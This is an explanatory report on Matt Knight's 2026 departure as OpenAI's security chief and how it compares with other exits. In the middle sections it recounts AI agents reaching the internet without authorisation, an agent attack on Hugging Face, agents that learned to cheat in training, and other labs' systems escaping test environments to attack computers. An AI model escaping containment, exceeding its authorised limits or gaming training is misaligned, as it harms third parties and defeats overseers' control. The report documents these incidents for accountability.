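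The two versions differ less than they seem to, since both have separate people in charge of separate risks, which TNW notes is not in dispute. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI. TNW also gives the argument for the change, that risk specialists may learn more, and earlier, if they work beside the engineers who build the models. The reorganisation came after the attack, so it cannot have caused it.

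### From Brockman's essay to the California lawsuit

In an August essay, *The Defender's Window*, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, as the attack on Hugging Face had made clear. OpenAI's index of security announcements, *Security*, dates the essay to 17 August, though some accounts place it in September.

According to the essay, OpenAI's models checked new code, sorted almost all security alerts before a person saw them, and searched continuously for routes an attacker could use. The company was also investing in older precautions such as isolating networks and limiting what each account could do. The essay is partly an advertisement, since Brockman recommends many of the same measures to other companies along with OpenAI products for carrying them out, including Codex Security (formerly Aardvark).

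According to 杨, OpenAI acknowledged in September that its latest models had again reached the internet despite the new safeguards, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most powerful models. On 28 September it also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised.

In October OpenAI disclosed a physical breach, the recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reported that several former employees were not surprised. A bug in a meeting room points to an insider or to a visitor who got past the building's security, and better monitoring of AI agents would not have helped. The breach can't be blamed on any particular security chief without a date for when someone planted the device.

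On 2 November OpenAI announced another security sprint, a period when staff focus on finding and fixing weaknesses. Researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. OpenAI also planned to raise its bounties for critical flaws more than fourfold, according to EconoTimes. The new maximum for an exceptional critical flaw is nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

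Higher rewards address Wardle's complaint about money and may persuade more researchers to look for bugs. They will not get reports to an engineer any faster, and could delay those reports by attracting more spam. The sprint may be more useful, because OpenAI's staff would be there to fix what Cathedral finds.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on this claim. The two employees' emails could matter a great deal, because a failure is harder to call unforeseeable if someone warned of it in writing.

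### Whether losing Knight weakened security

Knight left OpenAI in January 2026. The company's agents were on the internet by May, and outsiders had access to employees' accounts by July. No source says that security got worse because he left, and most of what is known about the year suggests other causes.

The timing is less suggestive because Knight had probably already handed the company's defences to Stuckey when he changed jobs around June 2025. The agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May 2026, about three and a half months after his farewell note but about eleven months after that handover. If his absence from the security department did harm, the harm should have started in mid-2025, and his resignation in January would have added little.

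Stuckey was also experienced. He had done the same job at Palantir and had been at OpenAI for 21 months by the time of the incident. His department's response on 5 July and his treatment of Hacktron are open to criticism, but they don't show that Knight would have done better. A hacker got into the staff messaging system while Knight was in charge, and OpenAI has never explained how. Knight also never had to contain hundreds of cooperating agents.

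Several of the important decisions were also made at least partly outside the security department. The executives who answered the two employees chose to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills, and its research teams trained agents that learned to cheat. Brockman admitted a misjudgement of what the models could do, and assessing that was mainly the job of safety and research staff. A CISO can object to such choices, but Knight could not have overruled the company's leaders even in his old post.

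Other AI companies had similar trouble. Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their systems had got out of test environments and attacked other computers, according to 杨. Knight's resignation can't explain those incidents, and more capable models are a likelier common cause. OpenAI had the largest number of worrying incidents, so something particular to the company may have made matters worse. Two proposed explanations don't depend on Knight's departure. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was about what you'd expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its rivals than securing its systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of its safety policy, blamed careless training as well as poor security.

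There is still a reasonable case that Knight's departure mattered. He had been at OpenAI since 2020, had worked with researchers during the training of GPT-4, and had spent his last year building an agent that breaks software to test it. Probably few people there knew both the security staff and the researchers so well. In May one team saw something that the leaders of the July response never learned about, and someone with his contacts might have heard of it and recognised what it meant. This is speculation, as nobody has reported that he played such a role after he changed jobs, or that colleagues missed him when the agents got out.

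Evidence for the inference would have to show that something changed because he left. For example, it might show that nobody took over a check he ran, that security staff left after he did, or that his contacts with the research teams lapsed. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the agents' activity, and that review could find such a change.

The inference would be much weaker if the arrangements that failed were already in place while Knight was there. Hacktron exploited a mistake in the single sign-on that could date from before the handover, in which case Knight's department made it. The inference would also be weaker if records showed that Stuckey's team had asked for stricter monitoring and executives refused, since they would probably have refused Knight too. Such records may come out in the California case, along with the dates of the two employees' emails.

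Casar has asked how many times in the past year a model running inside OpenAI acted outside its authorised limits. This may be the most useful figure, and a dated list of incidents would cover several months on each side of Knight's resignation. A sharp rise straight after January would not prove that he had been keeping the number down, because the models kept improving and OpenAI may have become better at noticing incidents. If incidents were already rising in the autumn of 2025, it would be hard to blame the increase on his departure.

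## How his exit compares with other departures from OpenAI

Knight gave a short, friendly explanation for leaving. Another way to judge his exit is to compare it with those of the five people in the table, whose reasons for leaving are better documented. They are not typical of people who leave OpenAI, because reporters pay most attention to those who quarrel with the company or start a new one.

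| Who left, and when | Stated reason | Public criticism | Successor | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ari Herbert-Voss, security researcher, 2022 | Concern about AI-assisted hacking | None reported | None reported | Founded RunSybil |
| Jan Leike, head of alignment, May 2024 | Safety was losing out to products | Strong | John Schulman took over alignment work; OpenAI dissolved Leike's team | Anthropic |
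| Jerry Tworek, vice president of research, January 2026 | Wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI | Mild and indirect | None reported | None in the Financial Times report |
| **Matt Knight, vice president of security products and research, January 2026** | Aardvark had launched | None | None named; Stuckey was already CISO | None known |
| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, July 2026 | None reported from him | None reported | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | None reported |
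| David Robinson, author of safety reports, October 2026 | OpenAI was not careful enough | Strong | None reported | None reported |

### Leike and Robinson, who criticised the company openly

Leike co-led Superalignment, a team working on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Lawfare. When Leike resigned, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. His best-known line, that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", supplied the headline for Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He then joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

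Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

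Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but he thought the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening the security of its research and testing systems.

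Knight's note contains no complaint of this kind. He also could not have been reacting to Robinson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, which happened almost six months after he announced his departure. If he had general doubts about the company's pace, he did not express them publicly when he left.

### Tworek and the move of resources to ChatGPT

Tworek's exit is the closest to Knight's in time. He left in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI, where he led work on models that reason through problems. A Financial Times investigation published on 3 February, eight days after Knight's note, covered his departure. The Irish Times reprinted it as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

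Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those not working on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

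Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Both sides could be right, since much long-term research is about language models, and the complaints came mainly from people who wanted to work on something else.

Tworek wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, leading to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change in strategy. Andrea Vallone, who researched how models should treat users in distress, joined Anthropic. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested his team's research was becoming promotion for the company.

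The newspaper did not mention Knight, and his departure does not fit the pattern well. Aardvark was a language-model product, the sort of work OpenAI was moving resources towards, and the company expanded it after he left.

This is not conclusive, because OpenAI's spending on the product after Knight left doesn't show what resources he had before. He was also responsible for research, which could have suffered while the product did well. And OpenAI merged Aardvark into Codex, which might have given Knight a reason to leave if he wanted to keep Aardvark separate. But nobody has reported that he was short of resources or opposed the merger, while several people described Tworek's dispute to the Financial Times.

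### Heidecke and the effect of a reorganisation

Heidecke's departure is harder to interpret than Tworek's. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, after the company merged its safety and research teams, PYMNTS reports. In a memo explaining the merger, Chen wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. That was the company's reason for the merger, but Heidecke may have left for a different one.

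Critics of the merger argued that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but conceded there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of a plan to cut safety checks and release products faster.

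Knight had also changed roles within OpenAI before he left, giving up the CISO post around June 2025. The new job let him work full time on Aardvark, which he had started himself while he was still CISO, and he stayed for roughly seven months, long enough to launch it. The change therefore seems unlikely to have been a way of easing him out, as sideways moves sometimes are for executives.

### Herbert-Voss and RunSybil

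Herbert-Voss, who studied AI-assisted hacking at OpenAI, is the closest match to Knight by profession. According to Goldman, he left and started RunSybil as a research project because by 2022 he could see how dangerous language models might become once criminals had them too. In 2023 he co-founded it as a company with Vlad Ionescu, who had led teams that tested Meta's defences by attacking them.

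RunSybil's agent, Sybil, explores a live application as a hacker would, trying to combine small flaws into a larger one and looking for ways past the login to sensitive data. Aardvark started from the source code instead. In the clinic example, Aardvark would read the code for the PDF button and find the missing ownership check, while Sybil would more likely log in as a patient, change the number in the web address and see whose results came back.

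In March 2026 RunSybil announced that it had raised $40 million. Khosla Ventures, whose founder Vinod Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI, led the round. The other investors included a fund run by Anthropic and the investment firm Menlo Ventures, as well as individuals from several technology companies, including OpenAI. Herbert-Voss evidently still had some support at OpenAI after leaving to start a security company.

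Investors were therefore paying well for Knight's kind of experience within weeks of his departure, and a security specialist could leave OpenAI for that reason without any grievance. His remark that he looked forward to exploring new ideas is consistent with planning a company. There has been no sign of one in the ten months since he left, but founders often work quietly at first, and RunSybil began as a research project.

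### How much a friendly farewell note can show

Departure notes are usually friendly, even when the person left on bad terms. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote on LinkedIn in August 2026 that she had "made the difficult decision to leave". The Information later described the phone call in which Greg Brockman told her that her time there was ending. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI, also posted amicable goodbyes in early 2026, but Musk then implied that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew (2026).

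Tworek's goodbye was more revealing. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". That was true as far as anyone knows, but he didn't mention the stand-off with Pachocki.

In his note, Knight wrote about OpenAI's growth, a common theme in departure announcements. Brad Lightcap also looked back on its growth from "a small research lab" when he announced his departure in August, according to Fortune.

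A friendly farewell note is weak evidence that an executive left contented. Suppose 100 contented and 100 unhappy executives leave a company, and 95 of the contented ones and 70 of the unhappy ones write friendly notes. Reading a friendly note should then raise the estimated chance that its author was contented from 50% to only 58%. A bitter note would be much stronger evidence of unhappiness, because 30 of the 35 people who didn't write a friendly note were unhappy.

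Employees who leave unhappy have reasons to be polite. They may need references or want to work with former colleagues again, and many hold shares. The Financial Times put OpenAI's value at $500 billion around the time Knight left. Knight, who joined in 2020, could own a valuable stake, though his holdings are not public. A shareholder who damages the company's reputation before a stock-market listing may lose money.

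Some departing employees are also bound by agreements. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that employees had already earned if they criticised the company after leaving. OpenAI then said it would not take those shares and would remove the clause from its standard papers. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. According to Bennett and Hudgins, the signatories also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. One signatory, the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders, discussed the letter in Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024).

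It is not clear what terms OpenAI's exit papers contained in January 2026 or whether Knight signed any such papers. Robinson, who left that year, felt able to criticise the company at length in an essay, but Knight's terms could have been different.

Knight also had a reason for discretion that Leike and Robinson did not. A former security chief who describes weak defences in any detail tells intruders where to look, whereas a safety researcher can complain that a company neglects safety without making the company easier to attack. Knight's silence is therefore weaker evidence that he was content than a safety researcher's would be, but it is not evidence of dissent either.

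### Whether OpenAI's turnover is unusual

In mid-August 2026, after Dresser and Lightcap announced their departures within three days of each other, Brockman told CNBC that executive departures at OpenAI were not unusual. He said the difference from other organisations was that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise", according to TNW. Knight's resignation supports his point, since few security executives' resignations make the news in several countries.

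But scrutiny can't explain why so many people leave. Testing Brockman's claim would require comparing the share of senior staff who leave OpenAI each year with the share at companies of similar size and age, and neither he nor his critics have offered those numbers. Investors were uneasy about the exits before the planned stock-market listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) gave a harsher explanation than Brockman's, saying OpenAI was belatedly removing leaders who had performed badly. The source was talking about the summer's departures, and nobody has said this of Knight.

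Long careers at OpenAI are rare. Robinson wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees" after three and a half years, though this was partly because the company had grown so fast that most of its staff were new. Most of the staff first appointed to the Safety and Security Committee had left or changed jobs by the time Knight resigned. He had stayed for five and a half years, so his departure needs less explanation than Dresser's after eight months.
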